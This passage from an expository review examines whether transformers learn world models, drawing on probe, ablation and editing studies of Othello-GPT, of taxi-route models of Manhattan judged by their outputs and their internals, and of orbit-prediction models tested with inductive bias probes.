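Probe readings for individual squares rise and fall through the first five layers and mostly settle by the sixth, as one would expect if the network were combining many rules that are each usually right. Lin and colleagues therefore conjecture that the network has no compact procedure for determining who owns each disc. The evidence for this conjecture is fairly weak, because they traced only one ownership rule in detail and could not rule out that the network also has a compact procedure alongside the local rules.

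### Rules for legal moves

The evidence is stronger for how the network computes legal moves from the board. A move to G1, for example, is legal if the opponent has a disc on F1 and the player has one on E1. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns like this, each made up of an empty square, a direction and a number of discs to trap. They found 610 neurons that detect patterns for a single move with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.99. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of all the patterns at that threshold, and 90.6% at a threshold of 0.9.

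Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Switching off one in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15%, so neurons there suppress moves. They may help even out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in the random games the network trained on. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

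In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The answers that predict high activity can be written as a rule, such as "this square is empty, the next is the opponent's and the one after that is the player's own". The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, or about 45%. Neurons that follow simple rules were most common in the sixth and seventh layers.

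To test whether the network uses these rules, the researchers chose two patterns for each square that would make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons for one of them. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when only the other pattern did. It dropped below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the first kind of case and 1.5% of the second. Without the 12 squares around the centre, these rates were 7.7% and 0.76%, about a tenfold difference, but the researchers left those squares out after seeing that the method worked poorly there. Even then, most moves kept much of their probability, so the network must have other ways of finding them.

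Neurons in the early layers apply versions of the rule about trapping discs, which Cao and colleagues call the flanking rule, to update who owns each disc. Neurons in the sixth and seventh layers apply it again to find the next legal moves. Singh and colleagues note that their trees miss some of the updating, including circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes these circuits.

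Although the rules are scattered, they seem to share one record of the board. Singh and colleagues erased the directions that a probe used to read a square after the sixth layer, then trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the level of random guessing, so there was no second copy that a linear probe could read.

### Why the network can't go move by move

Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game would, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. A comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* explains that when a layer processes the latest move, it can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. If the network finishes each board in the sixth layer, the finished board for move 19 comes too late to help build the one for move 20.

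This rules out the most natural design, a single component that computes which discs each move flips. That component would need each disc's owner before the move as input, which depends on its own earlier results. The network has to work with partly computed boards, and local rules that are usually right are one way to do this. These rules may be a sensible solution for a shallow network rather than a failure to learn a better one.

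### How well the network follows the rules

Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by drawing each move at random from its own predicted probabilities. An illegal move appeared in 115 of the games (11.5%), which works out to an error rate of about 0.2% per move. This is higher than the 0.01% error rate for the network's top predictions, because random draws sometimes pick moves to which the network assigns a low probability.

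They also calculated the chance of an illegal move directly from the predicted probabilities. It stayed at about 7% or less, ending at 7.1%. The main text presents this as the chance at a given move, but the appendix defines it as the cumulative chance up to that point in the game. The average at each point includes only games that are still legal, which helps explain why the figure is lower than 11.5%.

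To test whether the activations distinguish illegal moves from legal ones, the researchers replaced one move in a recorded game with an illegal move, and compared the result with a version in which the replacement was legal. They scored their detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a random illegal move a higher score than a random legal one. If two illegal moves score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legal ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the illegal move scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

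The linear probe for telling legal moves from illegal ones had an AUROC of 0.94. The probe for classifying moves as legal or as one of three kinds of illegal move was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though these break the simplest rule, possibly because it used activations from after the move, when the square is occupied whether or not it was before.

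The unsupervised detector measures how far the activations shift between moves and compares each shift with the usual one at that stage of a legal game. Shifts tend to be smaller after an illegal move. The 68% given earlier is an AUROC of 0.68. The AUROC was 0.76 for moves that trapped no discs and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. At its best threshold, the detector caught about 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones.

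The score improved when the researchers first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as combinations of a few features from a large set. The best of eight autoencoders gave an AUROC of 0.75. That may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best autoencoder using the same 500 games they scored it on.

Another test shows that the model's record of the board follows the flanking rule closely. In 1,000 positions, Cao and colleagues compared a move that flipped exactly one disc with another legal move that didn't flip that disc. The probe's readings of the disc after the two moves were about as far apart as 99.9% confidence that it was "mine" and 99.9% confidence that it was "yours".

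### Compact procedures for tracking reshuffled objects

Some transformers do learn compact procedures for tracking a state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after each shuffle, so unlike Othello-GPT, they were trained directly on the states. They consistently learned one of two algorithms.

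The associative algorithm combines neighbouring reshufflings. The model can combine *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, then combine the two results, and the outcome is the same as applying all four one at a time. Each layer can double the number of reshufflings that each result covers, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100.

The other algorithm first rules out half the possible orders, such as 60 of the 120 for five objects. Every reshuffling is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps, so the model can do this by checking whether the number of odd reshufflings so far is odd or even. It then finds the right order among the rest by combining reshufflings in a similar way to the first algorithm.

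Li, Guo and Andreas used a probe to tell which algorithm a model had learned. The probe could read this odd-or-even property from the middle layers only if the model used the shortcut. Swapping activations between sequences supported the same classification. These signs must appear if a model uses a given algorithm, but they don't prove that it does nothing else.

Both types were accurate on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, and then failed abruptly. Models that used the associative algorithm generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others did. The others still got the odd-or-even property right at some lengths where they got the full order wrong. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which algorithm a model learned. So two models can perform equally well on familiar inputs but compute the state differently and fail in different ways.

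Othello may be harder to compress in this way. A given reshuffling of five objects always moves them between positions in the same way, whatever order they start in, and any sequence of reshufflings is equivalent to one of the 120 possible reshufflings. In Othello, the effect of playing A4 depends on the whole board, so the combined effect of two moves has no short description until the network has computed where the discs are.

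### Whether local rules can make up a world model

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell argues that a world model should be causal, relevant to the system's task, abstract, and easy to use for answering questions. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove the linear-probe results for Othello-GPT and failed, and Mitchell accepts that its record of the board is causal and relevant. The local rules raise doubts about whether it is abstract and easy to use. Mitchell compares them to Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which predicted the planets' motion around the Earth using circles upon circles. Such a model can be accurate without being much like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. A person who knows Othello could start playing on a ten-by-ten board straight away, but rules about specific squares such as A4 and B4 would be little help there. Mitchell suspects that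 people form abstract models partly because they can't learn so many special rules.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a representation by what it encodes and how the system uses it, even if the computation behind it is inelegant. On their definition, a world model counts as causal if it affects the output. They accept that Othello-GPT also uses brittle heuristics, but say that a network can have a world model that explains only part of its behaviour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a human parallel. When a physicist catches a ball, their brain doesn't solve Newton's equations. It probably relies on many vague, overlapping regularities, but it still has a model of where the ball is going.

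Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, consider a sceptical comparison between Othello-GPT and a climate model. The climate model may have no variable for jet streams, and nobody would say it understands them, even though an expert could find them in its output. They answer that Othello-GPT's record of the board is different because a linear probe can read it and editing it changes the network's moves. This answer seems right. Lee and colleagues also found that the record encodes every square in much the same way, even though the rules that fill it in are local.

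Still, how the model computes the board must matter somewhat, or a look-up table that wrote out the board would also count. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* suggests asking whether a description of what a system has learned would have to grow in proportion to the number of training examples. Othello-GPT trained on about 1.2 billion positions (20 million games of about 60 moves each) but has only 25 million adjustable numbers, so it can't have stored a separate answer for each position. Its rule for A4 contributes to the record in any game where that pattern comes up.

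The rules may also be less of a jumble than they look. Another comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran all its steps in parallel. The important question is whether a short description could generate all the checks. One can for the legal-move patterns: an empty square, then one or more opposing discs in a straight line, then one of the player's own. Applying this to all 64 squares gives 1,036 patterns. That total includes 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can play, so the neurons cover a larger share of the usable patterns than the percentages suggest. These neurons look much like a general rule written out case by case, but the A4 rule does not, because it ignores who owned the discs before the move.

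There is good evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model in the sense of a representation of the current board. The evidence that it models the rules by which the board changes is weaker, at least if that means having a compact procedure. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish tracking the state of the world from grasping a principle. Their example of grasping a principle is a small transformer trained on addition that wraps around at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised the training examples, then learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle, which gave the right answer for sums it had never seen. Nobody has found anything comparable in Othello-GPT.

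### What each view predicts for unfamiliar positions

If the network has learned only local rules, it should fail where those rules are missing or conflict, whereas a position's rarity should matter much less if it has learned the general rule, even in a parallel form. The tests with withheld openings and the edits that created unreachable boards don't settle which it has learned, because both views predict success on new positions made up of familiar patterns.

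Rare patterns would be a better test. A move that traps six discs in one line is no harder under the general rule than a move that traps one, but random games provide few chances to learn a separate rule for it. Lin and colleagues suggest checking whether the network's errors fall in such rare cases. In chess, adversaries have found positions where models fail despite nearly perfect scores on ordinary games. This fits the sceptical view, although those models may work differently from Othello models.

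Symmetry offers a cleaner test. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* proposes changing features of a situation that shouldn't affect the answer and checking that the predictions stay the same. For example, after D6, E6 and F6, White can play C4, C6 or E7. Rotating the board 180 degrees turns the same game into E3, D3 and C3, after which White can play F5, F3 or D2. Researchers could remove every training game with a certain pattern in one corner but keep games with the same pattern in the opposite corner. A network with a general rule should still handle the removed pattern, while one with separate rules for each square should fail there and almost nowhere else.

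Mitchell's ten-by-ten board is a less fair test for the existing network, which has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail regardless of what it had learned. A more informative test would be to continue training the network on the larger board and count how many games it needed. Fast learning would suggest that it could reuse what it had learned about trapping discs.

Failure on any of these tests would show that the network's model of the board works only in a narrow range of situations. The network could still have a record of the board in ordinary games.

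## A taxi-route model judged by its output and by its internals

A test on unfamiliar inputs can show that a model fails, but the cause of the failure may be hard to identify. Two studies of the same models, trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, came to opposite conclusions about whether the models had learned the street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the routes the models wrote and concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of one of the models and found an accurate map, which the model used to navigate.

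### When two states differ

Vafa and colleagues based their tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two states differ if some continuation is valid from one and not from the other. Sequences that allow exactly the same continuations can share a state, so the smallest possible system has one state for each group of such sequences.

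Telling two states apart may take a long continuation. The next token alone may not be enough, as with the repeating pattern of 0, 1 and a random bit.

A model that always allowed exactly the valid next turns would also allow exactly the valid routes, because a route is valid only if every turn in it is valid. But a model can predict valid next tokens almost every time without representing the state at all. Vafa and colleagues show this with cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is valid if its column has room. Suppose a model gives every column a probability of one in seven, whatever the board. If each column holds 1,000 discs, it is full in only one of its 1,001 possible states. All seven columns therefore have room in about 99.3% of board states, and in those states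 any move the model outputs is valid.

Even on a small board, most continuations don't help tell two states apart. Vafa and colleagues describe a pair of boards where the shortest continuation valid from only one of them has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are valid from both.

### Compression and distinction

These examples led to two measures that use only a model's output. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

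The compression test checks whether a model treats two routes to the same state alike. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one route, then check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model gives any token in the 30 continuations a probability below the threshold. Compression precision is the share of pairs that pass.

Distinction tests whether a model separates routes that lead to different states. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are valid from state 1 but not from state 2, and let *M* be the set of continuations that the model accepts after a route to state 1 but rejects after a route to state 2. Distinction recall is

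|*B* ∩ *M*| / |*B*|,

the share of the true differences that the model respects. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own shortest distinguishing continuations that really are valid from state 1 and not from state 2. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board has a recall of zero, because it accepts the same continuations everywhere.

### Manhattan from turn-by-turn directions

Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections linked by 9,846 one-way street segments. They took start and end points from real taxi rides and wrote each route between them as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on "noisy" shortest routes, with random delays added to the streets to imitate traffic. They trained a third on 91 million random walks, with the end of each walk as the destination.

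All three models wrote valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time for new pairs of origin and destination. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. Linear probes could also read the taxi's location from the activations. The new measures gave a much less favourable picture:

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Location decoded | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
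|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model could tell different states apart almost perfectly, but it often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after another route to the same state. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers checked only one turn ahead. The score also rose to 99% when the threshold for accepting a continuation was one in a million, but distinction recall fell to 11% because the model then accepted almost anything.

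Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's output from 6,400 routes it generated. Their algorithm drew the real street whenever a turn was legal. When a turn was illegal, it added a false street to whichever nearby intersection allowed the rest of the route to continue for longest. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, the researchers randomly mislabelled turns in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the researchers concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional slips in writing directions from a correct map.

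The researchers also tested whether the models could cope with detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn. With a 1% chance, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 0.99 to 0.69, and with a 10% chance it fell to 0.08. When the replacement was the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, a 1% chance reduced the share to 0.66. The shortest routes average about 39 turns, so about a third of them would include at least one detour at the 1% rate. About a third failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

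The random-walk model was far more robust. With a 50% chance of a random detour at every turn, 97% of its routes were still valid. The test replaced turns and left every street open, although in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes the sharp drop as the effect of closing 1% of streets. At a 1% detour rate, the random-walk model's share of valid routes did not fall.

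In Othello, the output measures agreed with the earlier probes and edits. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Replacing 10% of moves with random legal ones left 97% of the random-game version's games valid, compared with 5% for the championship version.

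Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged the same new statement differently after two equivalent sets of clues. All eight models are now well behind the best, so current models may score differently.

### The map inside the random-walk model

In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa describes the taxi model as "reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". Beckmann and colleagues tested the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, and their findings were quite different from Vafa's description.

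The researchers first looked for a direction in the activations for each intersection by averaging the activations from rides passing through it and subtracting the average for all intersections. Using these averages, they could correctly identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time in new rides. A linear readout of the directions also predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections it had not been trained on, with an *R*² of 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network.

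To find out whether the model uses its record of the taxi's location, they "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at intersection *X*, one turn from its destination. Another intersection, *T*, is also one turn away, but in a different direction. The researchers change the activations *h* in the eleventh layer to

*h* + 1.5*u*_T − 1.5*u*_X,

where *u*_T and *u*_X are the directions for the two intersections. If the model uses this record, its next turn should be the one that leads from *T* to the destination, even though the list of turns still places the taxi at *X*. In a sample of 200 cases, this happened 93% of the time. It never happened without the edit, and it happened 8% of the time with directions for random intersections. Across 4,202 intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the cases for 94%.

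A street map has to show how places connect as well as list them. Beckmann and colleagues found that the direction for an intersection also encodes which turns are legal there. When they passed that direction straight to the part of the model that scores the next token, the output was exactly the right set of turns for 99.4% of intersections.

They used two tests to check whether the model also encodes where each street leads. In the first, they inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which of 4,516 candidate intersections had the largest increase in signal. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. In the second, they trained probes to predict where a given turn would lead from the taxi's current location. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, including for turns the taxi did not take.

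The two tests don't always agree. In a smaller model trained on the same random walks, the insertion test results got worse during much of training while the probe results improved. The researchers think the insertion test may be too artificial, because it gives the model only one earlier location.

The model normally uses many earlier locations to track the current one. After about 30 turns, the current intersection could be read from its activations 99.8% of the time. When the researchers removed the location information from all the earlier turns, this fell to 14.8%. When they kept the last six locations, it was 91.7%. Removing information about which turns the taxi had taken, but not the locations, had almost no effect. So the model updates a running record of the taxi's location instead of recomputing it from the list of turns. The language models that Tang and colleagues tested on boxes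 and their contents differ in this respect.

The model also needs a way to choose between legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found two directions that together work as a compass, encoding the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi's path over the next 12 turns differed from that bearing by a median of 18.1°. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of the taxi's turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random pair of directions had no such effect.

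### Why a model with a good map takes illegal turns

The model represents each of thousands of intersections as a direction in a small part of the residual stream, so the directions overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other direction is 48°, where 90° would mean no overlap. Activity that strengthens the signal for the right intersection therefore also strengthens the signals for some wrong ones. If the right signal is weak, a little noise can make a wrong one stronger.

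This often does no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the right one too. The model can then recover its place from the locations it recorded earlier.

The 6,400 routes used to reconstruct the map made such errors more likely. Half of their destinations were at least 32 turns from the start, compared with a median of 9 turns in the training rides. In new test rides of this kind, the taxi had sometimes made 60 turns and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such points made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test rides, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. The signal for the taxi's location was much weaker at these points.

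The illegal turns fell into four main groups. For each one, Beckmann and colleagues cleared the noise from the part of the activations that encodes location, leaving the signal for the true intersection unchanged:

| State of the location record | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed by clearing the noise |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong but related intersection is strongest | 25% | 80% |
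| The right intersection is strongest, but wrong ones still affect the output | 24% | 90% |
| The record is corrupted, and an unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| The model is also inclined to end the ride | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal turns were unlucky draws, in which the model had given illegal turns a total probability below 0.1%.

The researchers could also cause errors. They strengthened the signal for a wrong intersection in 400 states where the model had located the taxi correctly. With a strong enough edit, the model's top choice became an illegal turn in 48% of cases, and all of these turns would have been legal at the wrong intersection. An equally strong edit in a random direction caused illegal turns in 12% of cases.

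The compression test fails for similar reasons. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed, the activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The errors came later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the same routes and moved only the destination, from under 5 turns away to more than 60, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, but the model still located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in 99.8% of cases.

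The strictness of the test makes this worse. Suppose an otherwise coherent model errs at random on one turn in a thousand. Thirty continuations of 40 turns contain 1,200 turns, so the chance that it makes no errors is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%. A low compression score can therefore come from rare errors.

Results from Teoh and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained smaller models on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and reported compression scores of 0.65 with ordinary training and 0.71 with their additional task. But they tested only destinations within 50 turns, to avoid confusing a faulty map with poor long-range planning. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test on these two models, the scores were 0.52 and 0.56, while the older, larger model scored 0.52. So most of the apparent improvement probably came from the easier destinations.

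### Weighing the two studies

The studies agree that the random-walk model writes some impossible routes, and that it does so much more often when the destination is far away or the ride is unusual. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the world as accepting all the valid sequences and no others. By that definition, the model has not recovered Manhattan, whatever is found inside it. They were mistaken, however, to treat the false streets in the reconstructed map as evidence of what the model had learned about Manhattan.

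The control with mislabelled turns doesn't rule out that the model has an accurate map, because it simulates the wrong kind of error. After a mislabelled turn, the rest of the route still fits the taxi's true location, so the algorithm can usually draw a short false street to the next intersection. If the model has the taxi's location wrong, the following turns may fit a location several blocks away, and the algorithm will draw a street to get there. A model with an accurate map could therefore still produce the flyovers if it tracked the taxi's location badly.

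Output tests are still informative. They exposed failures that weren't visible in next-turn accuracy, as adversaries did for chess models, and they correctly ranked the random-walk model above the other two. But they measure the combined result of the map, the record of the taxi's location, the compass and the decision to stop, so a low score doesn't identify which of these failed. A high score can also mislead, because a model can be consistently wrong. Early in the training of a smaller model, compression reached 0.40 when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

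Better output tests could narrow down the cause. If the model's internal map contains a false street, the model should make the same illegal turn at the same intersection whichever way the taxi arrived. If the model loses track of the taxi, its illegal turns should depend on the route and be ones that would be legal somewhere else. Researchers can also apply the idea of compression to the internals. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measured how much the sets of active neurons overlap for two prompts. In transformers that write out intermediate steps, the overlap was large when the prompts led to the same state and small when they didn't, as expected.

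The re-analysis also has limits. Researchers who already knew the street map pieced together the model's internal map from several tests, choosing the layer where each test worked best. They could read coordinates from the model's representations of intersections, but did not show that the model uses them. They also did not find it planning routes street by street. Tracking legal turns and compass direction is enough to explain much of its navigation.

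Their explanation of the failures is also incomplete. When they strengthened the signal for the taxi's true location after every turn, the share of long rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. But success on the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The edit didn't remove the noise, so these figures may understate how much losing the taxi's location contributes to the failures, but something else could still cause some of them.

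Overlap between intersections may matter less than it appears. In the smaller model trained with the additional task, intersections overlap more than in the large model, with an average angle of 42° to the nearest neighbour. Yet on long rides, the signal for a wrong intersection was strongest only 0.24% of the time, compared with 1.52% in the large model. The smaller model had trained for longer, which may have helped keep the right signal strong.

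The internal evidence is still much stronger than the output evidence on whether the random-walk model contains an accurate map. The edits changed the model's turns as expected from the map, and the researchers could both cause and repair the errors that had made the map look incoherent.

### The models trained on shortest routes

The good news about the random-walk model does not extend to the other two. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same tests to all three:

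| Test | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleporting usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection decoded correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

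Both shortest-route models represent direction internally but show little sign of an accurate street map. This fits the sharp drop in their performance after detours, because a sense of direction isn't enough to determine which streets exist. For these models, the pessimistic conclusion from the output tests seems right.

Probes could read the taxi's location from these models more than 90% of the time, but someone who knows the origin, the destination and the number of turns so far can often work out where a taxi on the shortest route must be. A baseline that predicts location from those three facts alone would show how much of the probes' accuracy requires a record of location. In the shortest-route model, a trained probe read location more accurately than the averaging method (92% against 54%) but was worse at teleporting the taxi (20.5% against 35.5%), so decoding accuracy was a poor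 guide to what the model used.

The amount of training data can't fully explain the difference. The model trained on noisy shortest routes processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, while the random-walk model processed 4.7 billion. The kind of route probably matters more. Shortest routes seldom show what happens after an unusual turn, so a model can predict them well without learning most of the streets around each intersection.

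Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on four-by-four grids. The names of the squares changed in every sequence, so the models had to work out each layout from the prompt. A model trained on random walks could complete loops just as well when the researchers erased its activations for all past directions from the eighth layer onwards. By then, it had combined the directions into a record of position that worked without them. Models trained to find shortest paths continued to rely on the past directions through all 12 layers, even after further training with random walks in the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the shortest-path models learned only to write the answer, while the other model learned to predict the walk.

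### Knowing the streets and losing the taxi

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. The random-walk model has such a map, at least for choosing its next turn. Its record of location also does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria. The record is accurate in ordinary rides, and the same decoding method works for almost every intersection. The record also stays the same when the taxi arrives by a different route, a form of coherence the compression test had seemed to rule out. The teleporting edits show that the model uses the record.

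Making mistakes with a good map doesn't count against having beliefs. People who know a city well can still get lost, and we say they have true beliefs about the streets and a false one about where they are. The model likewise has a lasting map, stored in its weights, and a record of the taxi's current location, which can be wrong while the map stays intact.

The model made these mistakes by itself, unlike those caused by the Othello edits, so they can also be used to test for misrepresentation. In a quarter of the illegal turns, a wrong but related intersection had the strongest signal, and removing that signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 55%. This is good evidence that the model was misrepresenting where the taxi was. The other illegal turns are less clearly misrepresentations. When the right intersection has the strongest signal but others interfere, or when the whole record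 is corrupted, it is hard to identify a particular false belief about the taxi's location.

The random-walk model is a good candidate for what Beckmann and Queloz call understanding the state of the world. No short rule generates all 9,846 of Manhattan's streets, so there is little chance of finding a compact principle, and most of what there is to know is a list of local facts. The doubt about Othello-GPT's local rules therefore matters less here.

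The case is also a problem for the view that behaviour alone settles what a system believes. A dispositionalist will conclude from ordinary rides that the model knows the streets, but may conclude from long or diverted rides that it doesn't. People also make mistakes in unusual conditions, such as exhaustion or confusion, and we don't usually decide that they never knew their way around. But to excuse the model's errors in the same way, a dispositionalist would need to know what caused them, and the routes alone did not show that.

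## Whether learned structure is used on new tasks

The random-walk taxi model uses its map of Manhattan to choose the next turn, and researchers haven't found that it uses the map for anything else. A person who knows the same streets can also give directions, guess a fare or notice a mistake in someone else's route.

A person can normally use a belief for many different tasks. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six can use that belief to decide when to leave home, to warn a friend, or to infer that a light in the window at seven means the owner is working late. Some other states inside a person are used in only one computation. The brain uses slight differences between the two eyes' images to work out how far away things are, but people can't use those differences to answer a question or make a plan, and few would call the brain's representation of them a belief.

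Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" in some context if it plays no causal role in the model's response there, and "flexibly deployable" if the model can use it in contexts unlike the one that produced it. Flexible deployability is a matter of degree, and failure on one new task doesn't prove much, since a student can know a formula without seeing that it applies to an exam question.

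### The inductive bias probe

One way to test for transfer is to give a trained model a few examples of a new task and see how it generalizes. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their test an "inductive bias probe", although it doesn't read a model's activations. They fine-tune copies of the model on many small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state, then compare the copies' answers for new inputs.

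One of their test worlds is a row of numbered squares. A walker starts on square 1, and each token moves the walker right (R), left (L) or not at all (S). The sequences RSS and RRL both end on square 2, while RRS and RSR both end on square 3. Each made-up task gives every square a random label, 0 or 1. Suppose researchers fine-tune four copies of a model on four such tasks, using other sequences as examples, and get these answers:

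| Correct labels for squares 2 and 3 | RSS | RRL | RRS | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let φ(*x*) be the state that input *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) the answer that a fine-tuned copy gives. The model's bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)),

the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same answer. The table has two such pairs and four tasks, which makes eight comparisons. The answers match in seven, so R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875.

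The bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)),

the probability that two inputs with different states get different answers. Four pairs and four tasks make 16 comparisons. The answers match in 10, so D-IB is 1 − 10/16, or 0.375. Even a perfect learner would score only 0.5, because the two squares have the same label in half the tasks. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model has to do well on both measures, since one that always gave the same answer would respect state perfectly and distinguish nothing.

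This test has the advantage of not depending on how the model encodes the state. It applies equally to a model that records Othello discs as "mine" and "yours" and to one that records them as black and white.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals and had to predict the next positions. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement.

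In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how an orbit continues. These quantities vary continuously, so the researchers measured how similar the model's answers were for two inputs, using

*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −E[(*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′))²],

where E is the average over 100 small tasks. They compared this with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

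They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and star and *r* is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The model's predictions for the remaining points were poor, while an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well.

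To find the law the predictions implied, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 more varied systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the model's predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so it depended on the planet's mass but not on its distance from the star. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

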